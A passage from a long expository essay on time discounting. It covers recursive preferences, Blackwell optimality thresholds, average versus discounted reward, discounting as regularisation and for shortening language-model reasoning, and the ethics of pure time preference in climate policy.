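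These preferences are consistent in that the agent never makes a plan it will later want to change. The paper also shows that the agent's optimal policies keep many convenient properties of ordinary MDPs that constrained problems lose. But it is unclear whether anyone really has such preferences. A person who put safety strictly first would take any detour, however long, to reduce the chance of an accident by one in a trillion. And if the estimated risks of two routes are almost never exactly equal, the second aim will hardly ever affect the choice.

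Ignoring small differences in risk can make preferences cyclic. Suppose a driver chooses the faster of two routes if their risks differ by less than one in a million, and the safer one otherwise. Three routes have risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a million, and the riskier ones are faster. The driver prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third. Dropping continuity is coherent, but a practical rule for small risks probably has to give safety a finite weight against speed.

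### A coin tossed today or next year

Discounted expected utility also cannot represent a preference about when a person learns the outcome. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether someone wins a prize that arrives in two years. The toss can happen today or in a year, and learning the result early would not change anything the person does. The expected discounted sum is the same in both cases, but some people would prefer to know today, while others would rather wait and keep hoping.

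Even an agent with a fixed γ would want early news if it allowed better plans. The disputed preference is for early news that has no practical use.

David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a model of such preferences in 1978. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, describes it as an extension of Koopmans's recursion from sure streams to lotteries that resolve over time. In the model, the utility of consuming c now and facing a lottery m over next year's situations is

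U(c, m) = W(c, E[U′]),

where U′ is the utility next year and E averages over m. If a coin lands before this year's consumption, the person averages U over its results. If it lands afterwards, the person averages U′ inside W.

Suppose winning is worth 100 next year and losing is worth 0, and consider three forms of W for this year's fixed consumption:

| W as a function of v, the average utility next year | Coin lands today | Coin lands next year | Preference |
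|---|---|---|---|
| v | 50 | 50 | none |
| v²/100 | 50 | 25 | early |
| 10√v | 50 | 71 | late |

The agent prefers uncertainty to be resolved early if the function W curves upwards, and late if it curves downwards. If W is a straight line, R + Γv, the agent is indifferent and the recursion is the same as Pitis's, which assumes that the agent does not care whether a lottery over continuations is resolved before or after an action. Kreps and Porteus drop that assumption but keep expected utility for the lotteries at each date.

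Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed the best-known special case in 1989:

V = [ (1−γ)c^ρ + γ(E[V′^α])^(ρ/α) ]^(1/ρ).

V is the value now, V′ is the value next year, and γ is a fixed discount factor. The person's aversion to uneven consumption over time is 1 − ρ, and their aversion to risk is 1 − α. Both ρ and α are nonzero in this form of the formula. If α = ρ, raising V to the power ρ turns the formula into discounted expected utility. If α is less than ρ, the person is more averse to risk than to uneven consumption and prefers uncertainty to be resolved early. If α is greater than ρ, the person prefers it to be resolved late.

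For a simple calculation, let ρ = 1, α = −1 and γ = 0.5. A woman consumes 1 today, 1 next year, and either 4 or 1, with equal chance, in the third and last year. The value in the last year is what she consumes that year. With α = −1, the certain equivalent of a lottery is the harmonic mean of its outcomes, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals.

If the coin lands next year, the lottery over 4 and 1 is worth 1.6. Next year's value is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.3, and today's is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.15. If the coin lands today, next year's value is either 2.5 or 1. That gamble is worth as much to her as a certain 1.43, so today's value is about 1.21. She would give up about 5 per cent of her consumption in every year to hear the result early, even though she cannot act on it.

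It seems irrational of her to pay that much for useless news. A person who suffers from waiting could answer that uncertainty is unpleasant, but an ordinary reward could represent that unpleasantness if the state recorded what the person knows. The Epstein–Zin formula has no term for anxiety and derives the premium only from her attitudes to risk and uneven consumption. Two numbers, ρ and α, determine those two attitudes and her attitude to when the news comes, so the formula cannot describe someone who is more averse to risk than to uneven consumption but does not care when the news comes.

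On the other hand, her preferences never lead her to abandon a plan, because W rises with the utility of what follows. Giving up indifference to when uncertainty is resolved also lets her combine a fixed γ below 1, extra aversion to risk, and the same rule at every date. The earlier calculation showed that no one can combine all three while maximising the expected utility of a discounted sum. Whether the gain justifies a willingness to pay for useless news is a matter of judgement that consistency alone does not settle.

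### The smallest memory that preferences need

The tenant needed to remember a running total, and other people may need to remember a habit or a past disappointment. Haskell asks how small this memory can be, over a finite number of periods, for a person whose preferences depend on the whole history of states and consumption.

The model separates attitudes to time and risk much as the Epstein–Zin formula does. After a history h, the utility of consuming c and then following a plan is

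U = W(h, c, M(h, next-period utilities)).

The risk aggregator M turns the uncertain utilities of the next period into a certain equivalent, which the time aggregator W combines with current consumption. Both aggregators may depend on the history. The axioms require a complete, transitive and continuous ranking. They also require a form of dynamic consistency, in which a plan that is at least as good as another in every possible next state must be at least as good now. More consumption now must be better if later utilities stay the same, and current consumption must not affect the ranking of risks to later utility. Haskell also assumes that the available plans are rich enough to supply certain equivalents. The axioms do not include independence or memorylessness.

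To find the smallest memory, Haskell groups histories together if they meet three conditions:

1. They end in the same physical state.
2. The person is indifferent between following any given plan after one history and following the same plan after the other.
3. They remain equivalent when the same consumption and next state follow both.

Each group becomes one state of a new model. The third condition ensures that this state can be updated each period without the full history. Haskell proves that this is the smallest memory for a given utility scale, meaning that any other adequate memory distinguishes at least the same groups. If the available choices also depend only on the new state, and some continuity conditions hold, solving a Bellman equation on these states gives a policy that is optimal among all policies that use the full history.

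The result does not guarantee a small memory, since in the worst case every history forms its own group. The smallest memory also depends on how utility is scaled, not only on what the person would choose. Suppose two people have exponential utility with λ = 1, and one has already received a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. If utility counts only future rewards, another reward of 1 is worth 0.63 to both, and neither has to remember the past. If utility is the increase in lifetime utility, that reward is worth 0.63 to the first person and 0.23 to the second, so the memory must include the running total. Both scales lead to the same choices after every history, because past rewards multiply the differences in utility between all later options by the same positive number.

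The second condition therefore relies on comparisons between different pasts, which no choice can reveal, just as Pitis's axioms rely on comparisons between different starting states.

Under further assumptions, Haskell divides the memory into beliefs, which affect the evaluation of risk, and tastes, which affect current utility and time preference. Without those assumptions, an observer may be unable to tell from behaviour whether a memory affects beliefs or tastes. For example, if a climber gives less weight to the future after a serious accident, the memory of it may have changed either their estimate of the chance of survival or their time preference.

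## Discounting as an aid to computation

In many programs, the programmer chose the discount factor γ to make the calculation work, not to express how much the future matters. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, observe that in some applications γ is just "a parameter introduced artificially for algorithmic purposes". Defending this practice requires showing that discounting helps the calculation and that the chosen γ does not distort the answer.

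### How discounting shrinks errors

The simplest way to solve an MDP is to guess a value for every state and improve the guess repeatedly. One update replaces the guess V by TV, where

TV(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + γ · E V(s′) ].

Suppose two guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in every state. For any one action, the rewards cancel, so its scores under V and W differ by γ times an average of differences between V and W, which is at most γd. If the best action under V scores x, it scores at least x − γd under W, so the maximum under W is at least x − γd. The same argument works with V and W exchanged, so after one update the two guesses differ by at most γd in every state.

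The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so an update leaves them unchanged. Setting W to the true values in the result shows that each update multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. The result also implies that the equation has only one solution, because an update would have to bring two different solutions closer together while changing neither.

After k updates the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error, so cutting it a hundredfold takes at most log 100 / log(1/γ) updates, rounded up. The initial error also tends to grow with γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true values can be as high as 1/(1−γ), so an initial guess of zero everywhere may be wrong by that much.

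| γ | Updates to cut an error a hundredfold | Updates from a guess of zero to an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 11,508 |

These numbers cannot be improved in general. If a guess is too high by the same amount c in every state, one update leaves it too high by exactly γc, so with γ = 1 the error would never shrink.

However, the proof also works when γ varies with the state and action, provided all its values stay below a single limit less than 1. The convenience of shrinking errors is therefore a reason to discount, but not to use a fixed rate.

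Discounting also does not make every algorithm fast. Policy iteration computes the full value of one policy, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and repeats. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, even when nothing is random and each state offers at most two actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik cite an upper limit for this algorithm that grows roughly with 1/(1−γ), so the slow cases must have γ extremely close to 1. If all rewards are small whole numbers, policy iteration is fast when the objective is average reward but can still be slow with discounting.

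### A threshold above which γ stops mattering

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that any MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal, and its existence supports the view of γ as a tool.

For a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the values of the states solve a set of linear equations in which γ appears in the coefficients. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two policies' values in a given state. That difference is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies of this kind, there is a threshold below 1 above which no two of them change order in any state. A policy that is optimal at one γ between this threshold and 1 is therefore optimal at every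 γ in that range.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest cut-off above which every policy that is optimal for the chosen γ is also Blackwell optimal. In the two-loop problem the cut-off is 0.5, so 0.6 and 0.99 give the same optimal policy, and a programmer can choose between them for speed.

A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward, but it does not ignore the early steps. When γ is close to 1, the value of a policy is approximately

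g/(1−γ) + h,

where g is the average reward and h measures how much the policy gains or loses before it settles down. The agent that sits idle for a million steps before entering loop B has the same g as one that enters at once, but its h is lower by about a million. As γ approaches 1, differences in g decide the ranking, then differences in h, and then further terms that Arthur Veinott worked out in 1969. Someone who wants complete patience without indifference to delay can adopt this standard, and it contains no discount factor.

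Trying a few values of γ until the answer stops changing can fail to find the cut-off, as an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik shows. An agent chooses once among three actions. The first pays 1 immediately. The second pays nothing, then 6, then −8, which is worth 6γ − 8γ². The third pays nothing, then 8/3, then −16/9. The first action is best for γ below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2. But at exactly 3/4 the third action is also worth 1, so a program using that value may choose it, although it is not Blackwell optimal. The cut-off is therefore 3/4, not 1/2, and Grand-Clément and Petrik note that earlier papers often confused the two numbers. They also construct problems with only two policies in which the better one changes as many times as desired, at any chosen values of γ.

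### How close to 1 is close enough

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 after N steps. The later reward is worth 2γᴺ, so waiting is better when γ is above 2^(−1/N).

| Delay N | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.9931 |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent will wait at most 68 steps for a reward twice as large. For a robot that chooses an action 50 times a second, that is less than a second and a half. Every finite problem has a threshold below 1, but no single γ exceeds all of these thresholds.

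*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) studies a similar case. An agent can stay where it is and collect a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a place that pays 1 per step. Walking is better when γᴴ exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, γ must be above about 0.9954.

Knowing the threshold may not be enough, because approximate solutions can still be very bad. At γ = 0.9955 in this example, walking has a value of about 2.44 and staying about 2.22. An algorithm guaranteed to find a policy within 10 per cent of the best value may therefore return the policy of staying, which yields a hundredth as much reward per step in the long run. Denis proposes measuring a policy's regret against a Blackwell-optimal policy, at a discount factor high enough to favour the Blackwell-optimal one. The measured regret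 then includes this loss even if the solver used a low γ.

In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik gave a general bound on how large γ must be to be safe, based only on the size of a problem with rational rewards and probabilities. The threshold for a safe γ is a root of a certain polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and so is 1. Two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close, so the threshold must lie at least a certain distance below 1.

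That distance can be absurdly small. For a problem with five states, no randomness and whole-number rewards no larger than 2, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, improved it with stronger results about roots. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improved it again by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which gives simpler polynomials. For the same five-state problem the three formulas give:

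| Bound | γ that is certainly high enough | Updates to cut an error a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | about 10⁴⁶ |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 0.99992 | about 55,700 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 0.9938 | 740 |

The two-loop problem fits this description and has a true threshold of 0.5, so even the newest bound is conservative. The 2026 paper also corrects another 2025 bound, which relied on a published theorem that omitted a necessary condition.

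Better proofs can't remove the difficulty entirely. Allamigeon and colleagues describe an agent that can stay put for a reward of 0 or accept a reward of −1 to try to get through a series of doors. It has a 1 in M chance of passing each door, and if it fails, it ends up back at the start. Beyond the last door it earns 1 per step forever. With four doors and M = 10, an attempt succeeds with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the agent should try only if γ is above about 0.9999. An agent with γ = 0.999 never tries, although one that kept trying would eventually get through and then earn the highest average reward. Each additional door makes the gap between the threshold and 1 about ten times smaller.

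Most methods slow down as the discount factor approaches 1. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the work needed to solve a known problem grows roughly with 1/(1−γ), and for some methods that learn from samples it grows with the cube of that number, so a tenfold longer horizon can require a thousand times as much data. Linear programming is an exception. In theory, it can use even Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound, which is extremely close to 1, in a reasonable time, because the work depends on the number of digits needed to write γ. For deterministic problems, Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 that γ = 1 − 1/(8Wn³) is high enough to find the best average reward, where n is the number of states and W the largest reward. With 100 states and W = 2, this γ is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ below 1, whereas the newest bound for full Blackwell optimality is about 6 × 10⁻³¹ below 1.

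The approach also depends on the problem being finite. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) considers agents that know only a range for the transition probabilities and plan for the worst case. In one of its examples, the values of two actions cross infinitely many times as γ approaches 1, so the better action keeps changing however close γ is to 1, and no policy is Blackwell optimal.

Even in a finite problem, Blackwell's theorem justifies treating γ as a computational tool only for someone who already wants the patient policy. It shows that γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.99 rank the two loops the same way, but not that a person with γ = 0.4 has made a numerical mistake.

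### Averaging over the states a policy visits

Naik, Shariff and colleagues argued in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that researchers should stop discounting in continuing tasks. Continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic or managing a warehouse, do not break up into separate attempts.

Their argument starts from the fact that a large program cannot store a separate action for every state. It uses a formula with adjustable numbers instead, so a change that improves its behaviour in one state may make it worse in another. An optimal policy is usually defined as one that has the highest discounted value in every state, but there may be no such policy among those the formula can represent. One policy may be better in some states and worse in others, so a designer who wants to compare policies has to decide how much each state counts.

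A natural choice is to weight each state by the fraction of time that the policy spends there in the long run. Call this fraction d(s), and assume that it does not depend on where the agent starts. For a fixed policy, the values satisfy

v(s) = r(s) + γ · E v(s′).

Now average both sides over the states with weights d(s). The average of r(s) is the average reward, r̄. If the current state has distribution d, the next state has the same distribution, because d describes the long run. The average of E v(s′) is therefore the same as the average of v(s). Call it v̄. Then

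v̄ = r̄ + γv̄, so v̄ = r̄/(1−γ).

For any given γ, the factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for all policies, so ranking policies by v̄ is the same as ranking them by average reward, and changing γ only changes the scale. The same ranking holds for any other weights with a finite sum, which excludes hyperbolic weights. If the state starts with distribution d, the expected reward at every later step is r̄, so v̄ equals r̄ times the sum of the weights.

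The identity is correct, but v̄ evaluates each policy from the states that policy tends to visit, so two policies get different starting points. In the two-loop problem with γ = 0.4, loop A is better from the fork, yet loop B has the higher v̄, 1.67 against 0.83. An agent at the fork needs to compare the values of entering each loop from there, but v̄ gives the values of already being inside them.

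The difference matters when the agent must give up reward to reach a better position. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step where it is and could earn 1.01 per step elsewhere after a million steps without reward. Moving has the higher v̄ for every γ, because none of the million steps is part of the long run. But with γ = 0.999, staying is worth 1,000 from the agent's present position and moving is worth almost nothing. Average reward avoids the choice of a discount rate by giving no weight to any finite period, including the agent's whole working life if that is finite.

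Naik and colleagues consider judging policies by their discounted value from the starting states. They reject this because it gives "undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime", and an agent in a continuing task may never return to its starting states. Their objection is reasonable for a program that will run for years from an arbitrary starting point, but less convincing for a machine with one installation date and a limited life. In either case, it is a judgement about which times should count. Discounted value from a given starting distribution assigns one number to each policy, so it ranks all of them, even when the program can represent only some. The claim in the paper's title is therefore too strong.

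Naik and colleagues acknowledge that γ affects the policies of ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning, which choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 five steps later. It takes the smaller reward until γ passes 2^(−1/5), or about 0.87. The researchers doubt that programmers can avoid this problem by raising γ, because the threshold depends on unknown facts about the environment and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. They recommend maximising average reward directly.

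But average reward has its own computational problems. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the corresponding update does not always bring guesses closer together, and that its equation can have several solutions. The average can also jump when a policy changes only slightly. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a room and nothing after leaving, with no way back. If it never leaves, its average reward is 1. If it leaves with probability 0.0001 per step, its average is 0. With γ = 0.99, the discounted values are 100 and about 99. An algorithm that improves a policy by small adjustments can work with the discounted values, but it cannot detect the drop in average reward in advance.

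### A lower discount when data are poor

So far the difficulty has been that γ may be too low, but programmers sometimes lower it on purpose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a designer judges policies with an evaluation discount of 0.99. The designer has to estimate the transition probabilities from limited data, and the estimates put 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next states.

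With a solver discount γ, values range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), so this mistake can change the expected value of the next state by up to 0.01/(1−γ). The mistake recurs at every later step, which multiplies its possible effect by another 1/(1−γ). The total error in the value of a policy is therefore at most

0.01 · γ/(1−γ)².

At γ = 0.9, the worst-case error from noise in the estimates is 0.9, and values can reach 10. At γ = 0.99, the error can be 99 when values can reach only 100, so the estimated values might be worthless. A lower discount factor reduces the effect of noise, but it also gives less weight to real distant rewards. For a given policy, moving from 0.99 to 0.9 can reduce the value by as much as 100 − 10 = 90. Both errors are usually smaller than these worst-case figures. The best discount factor for the solver depends on the data, because better estimates reduce the error from noise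 but not the error from ignoring distant rewards.

Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer studied lower solver discounts in 2008, and Nan Jiang and colleagues did so in 2015. Amit and colleagues cite both for the idea that concentrating on short-term gains reduces variance. Their own contribution, in 2020, was to show what the lower discount does inside an algorithm. They studied temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value V(s) after each observed step by an amount proportional to

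r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Let the evaluation discount be γₑ. Multiplying this expression by γₑ/γ gives

(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V(s).

The first three terms are an ordinary adjustment with the higher discount γₑ and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, as a penalty on the square of V(s) would. If the size of each adjustment is changed suitably, the two algorithms produce exactly the same sequence of estimates. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.95 is equivalent to adding a penalty of about 0.021 times V(s)². Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise.

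They tested this in 1,000 random environments, each a four-by-four grid with random transition probabilities and rewards, one of which was high. The program saw one, two, four or eight journeys of 50 steps each and had to estimate the values of a policy that moved at random. The researchers compared its estimates with the true values at γ = 0.99. With few journeys, a lower discount factor gave clearly smaller errors. It helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent took a long time to move through the environment. An ordinary penalty on the size of the estimates worked about as well.

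Lowering γ is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty on large estimates. Since a programmer can replace one with the other and get the same numbers, the lower γ cannot be an expression of impatience. This equivalence supports the view of γ as a tool better than a successful experiment would. It does not depend on the 2020 experiments, which used small grids and provide little evidence about which γ to use in a large system today.

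### Current practice

Research still relies mostly on discounting. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph, concentrates on discounted problems and on tasks of fixed length. It describes average reward as a natural objective for continuing tasks and long-running control systems, but one that often requires substantially different techniques.

Programs that combine reinforcement learning with large neural networks usually set γ to 0.99 by default. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) examines this default in a program that adjusts a setting of a search algorithm during the search. Higher values of γ helped with planning over long horizons but made learning less stable. With a suitably shifted reward, 0.99 gave the most effective learning. The result concerns one kind of task, and it supports 0.99 because that value helps training,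 not because time saved later in the search matters less than time saved now.

Some methods estimate the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its mean. According to *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rojas and Lee, 2025), all such methods used discounted or undiscounted sums until 2025. Rojas and Lee developed versions for the average-reward setting, which performed competitively with average-reward methods that estimate only the mean.

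Reward centring is a compromise that keeps the discount but subtracts an estimate of the average reward from the reward at each step. Under the approximation g/(1−γ) + h, if the average reward is 1 and γ = 0.999, every state has a value near 1,000, while the differences that matter for choosing actions may be only a few units. Subtracting the average removes the large part that all the values share. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses this method for simulated robots that learn without being returned to a starting position at fixed intervals. It estimates the average reward with a running average of recent rewards, and cites a finding that this can work as well as a theoretically better estimate based on the errors in the values.

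For language models, by contrast, the total reward is finite without discounting, because each response has a finite length. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) train models to solve mathematical problems. A checking program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so with γ = 1 the expected reward is the model's accuracy. Models trained this way often write long chains of reasoning, which are slow and expensive to produce, so the researchers multiply the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens (words or parts of words).

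If a model succeeds with probability p and its correct responses take L steps on average, its discounted reward for γ near 1 is approximately

p · [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)].

When γ is close enough to 1, a more accurate policy is better, and length matters only when policies are equally accurate. Ayoub and colleagues prove this for a finite set of policies by adapting Blackwell's argument. The set may be restricted to policies a particular model can carry out.

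When each step is a single token, γ may need to be very close to 1, because a token is such a short step. Suppose one way of answering is right 90 per cent of the time after 100 reasoning tokens, and another is right 92 per cent of the time after 300. The more accurate one has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.99989. At 0.999, which would be light discounting in many robot tasks, the discounted reward is 0.81 for the shorter answers and 0.68 for the more accurate ones.

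The researchers therefore did not rely on a theoretical bound. For each model they tried several discount factors, kept those with training accuracy at least as high as without discounting, and selected the one with the shortest responses. They also produced more answers per question in discounted training where necessary, so that both methods learned from similar amounts of text. Some of the results on separate test problems were:

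| Model and test | Accuracy with γ = 1 | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens with γ = 1 | Tokens with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became shorter in every test, while accuracy stayed about the same in most. The ten-point gain on AMC 2023 is weak evidence because that test has only a few dozen problems. The loss on OLYMPIAD shows that matching accuracy in training does not guarantee matching it elsewhere. The models tested are also all small by 2026 standards.

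When the researchers applied γ to every token and not just to the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The models sometimes left out formatting that the checking program required, or dropped zeros from long numbers. In a test with a smaller model, lower values of γ reliably shortened the responses but could reduce accuracy.

The discount in this work does not represent impatience. Ayoub and colleagues note that a small penalty for each token would have much the same effect, and that penalty would clearly represent the computation used. Unlike the penalty, though, the discount gives no reason to keep a failed attempt short, because a wrong answer earns a reward of zero and discounting leaves it at zero.

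### Checking the policy against a separate objective

Ayoub and colleagues could treat γ as a tool because they had stated their objective without it. They wanted accuracy first and short responses second, and they could measure both. A designer who evaluates policies with a discount of 0.99, or by average reward, can likewise try several solver discounts and keep the policy that does best by that objective.

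Given a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after 100 steps, a solver with γ = 0.99 takes the 1 and a solver with γ = 0.995 waits. If the objective is the undiscounted total, waiting is better, and the designer can discard the lower γ. If the designer's only objective is the discounted sum with γ = 0.99, there is no other standard to check the policy against. Taking the 1 is then correct, and the designer has to defend that preference, even if 0.99 was only the default setting.

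Such a check is usually much easier than finding the best policy, since it only requires evaluating the policies at hand, but it cannot rule out a better one. In the problem with the doors, solvers with γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 all return the policy of staying put, so comparing their answers would not show that anything is wrong.

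## Whether impatience is a value judgement or a consequence of infinite horizons

A designer whose only objective is a discounted sum has to defend the discount. Economists and philosophers have argued about discounting mostly in public policy, where many of the later benefits go to people not yet born. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save, and assumed that later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and arose "merely from the weakness of the imagination". The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had taken the same view in the nineteenth century.

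Some of their opponents defend impatience as a value. Others think it needs no defence, because treating all dates equally leads to contradictions when there is no last date.

### Discounting goods and discounting welfare

Ramsey warned that the discount rate for welfare is not the rate for money. A person who can borrow and lend at 4 per cent is equally pleased with £100 now and £104 in a year, however she weighs her welfare in the two years, because she can exchange one sum for the other.

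The two rates are connected by a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule, which Greaves explains in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate:

r = δ + ηg.

The discount rate for goods, r, is about δ + ηg. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the percentage by which the weight on welfare falls each year. Consumption per person grows by g per cent a year, and each 1 per cent rise in consumption reduces the extra welfare from one more unit by η per cent. One more unit next year therefore adds about r per cent less to total weighted welfare than one more unit now, so an investment has to return at least that much to be worthwhile. With η = 2 and growth of 2 per cent, a planner with no impatience (δ = 0) still discounts goods at 4 per cent a year.

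The best-known disagreement over these numbers is between Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change and a 2008 study by William Nordhaus. Greaves attributes their different conclusions about how much to spend on climate policy almost entirely to their discount rates.

| | δ | η | g | r | Weight on welfare after 100 years | Weight on goods after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
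| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 90% | 25% |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 37% | 0.8% |

British government guidance of 2003 used a δ of 1.5 per cent, which leaves 23 per cent of the weight on welfare after a century. These differences in weight are large, but δ accounts for only 0.9 percentage points, or a quarter, of the 3.6-point gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates for goods. The rest comes from different forecasts of growth and different views about how much an extra unit of goods is worth to richer people.

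### The case for equal weights

The main argument against a positive δ is that a date is the wrong kind of fact to affect the value of welfare. In Greaves's example, the value of curing someone's headache may depend on her circumstances or what she deserves, but hardly on the year.

Greaves also reports an argument by Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or the next, and living in the next would be slightly better for her and no different for anyone else. But with δ at 1 per cent, a life a hundred years later has 37 per cent of the weight, so a planner would choose the earlier life unless the later one were 2.7 times as good. The case isolates the effect of the date, although real policies never move a particular person from one century to another.

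Weighting past events causes another difficulty. If the weights keep rising further into the past, a death a century ago was 2.7 times as bad as a death today. If they are equal for the past and fall only for the future, judgements change as time passes. Suppose Ben enjoys every doughnut equally and multiplies its value by 0.4 for each day he has to wait. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday, worth 0.4, to two on Wednesday, worth 0.32. By Wednesday neither day is in the future, so he counts them equally and wishes he had chosen the two. He could have predicted this regret on Monday. Greaves considers this regret less serious than the reversals of a hyperbolic discounter, because Ben never tries to undo a choice while it is still open.

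### What people prefer

One defence of impatience appeals to democracy. People discount their own future welfare, so a government that represents them should discount too. Economists who make this argument often infer the public's impatience from market interest rates.

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, reply that market rates do not clearly reflect social preferences, because most financial markets suffer from serious failures. Someone's impatience about her own life also does not reveal how she would treat other people. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, cites one survey in which people who were more impatient for themselves were less impatient about public policy, and another that found no connection between the two.

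People give mixed answers when asked directly about public policy. In a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, which both sides cite, 64 per cent of respondents considered a death from pollution 100 years from now as bad as one next year, and 80 per cent preferred saving 100 lives in each of three generations to saving 300 in the present one. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a δ of about 1.2 per cent. And 54 per cent preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years. If that choice reflects discounting, it requires a δ above 0.8 per cent.

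Survey answers depend so much on the question that a survey cannot supply a value for δ. A deeper problem is that the people whose welfare the policy would discount cannot take part in the survey. The democratic argument may explain what an elected government is allowed to do, but Ramsey claimed that the voters' preference is a mistake.

### Special concern for the near

Another defence accepts that welfare has the same value at every date but denies that people must be impartial. Kenneth Arrow compared discounting with the extra weight people may give to their own families. Lloyd goes further and argues that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives.

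Lloyd's main example is a woman trapped in a bunker who can stop only one of two armed missiles. One will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, and the other the 6,000 inhabitants of another town in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked would save the first town. A mild discount is enough to reach that answer, since any δ above about 0.26 per cent makes 6,000 deaths in seventy years count for less than 5,000 now. The case also makes it harder to blame discounting on a weak imagination, as Ramsey did, because the inhabitants are all strangers and one can stipulate that life in the two towns is much the same.

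The philosopher Simon Caney objects that a person's birth date, like their race or gender, is not a property that justifies unequal treatment. Lloyd answers that nearness in time, like friendship, is a relation between the person who acts and the person affected, and many philosophers accept that such relations create special duties.

According to Greaves, critics of Arrow's argument reply that such partiality belongs in a theory of what people may do, not in a measure of how good an outcome is. Someone can think it right to save the nearer town without thinking that the later deaths would be less bad. Lloyd relies on the same distinction when he says that the 64 per cent in Frederick's survey were judging how bad the deaths were, not whom they would have a duty to save. A defender can answer that the discounted sum is only meant to identify the most advisable action. But then the sum has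 to match the special concern that supposedly justifies it, and a sum with a fixed γ matches it badly.

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today outweighs about 20,900 deaths a thousand years from now. Lloyd thinks discounting is plausible only if the weight given to future events levels off above zero, which no fixed rate allows. With weights that level off, as with hyperbolic ones, a person who always measures delay from the present may change her plans as time passes, and an endless stream of good years has infinite value.

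Other versions of this defence use time as a proxy for something else. Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, proposes discounting for kinship and finds it most defensible for decisions that concern the global community as a whole. On this view the discount should depend on kinship, and there is no obvious reason why kinship should weaken by the same percentage every year.

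### The sacrifice that equal weights demand

Ramsey saw that his own assumption had an uncomfortable result, because adding up enjoyment for ever gives an infinite total. His model has a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, so he instead minimised the total amount by which enjoyment falls short of Bliss, which can be finite. Under the best plan, the rate of saving times the value of an extra pound of spending equals the present shortfall from Bliss.

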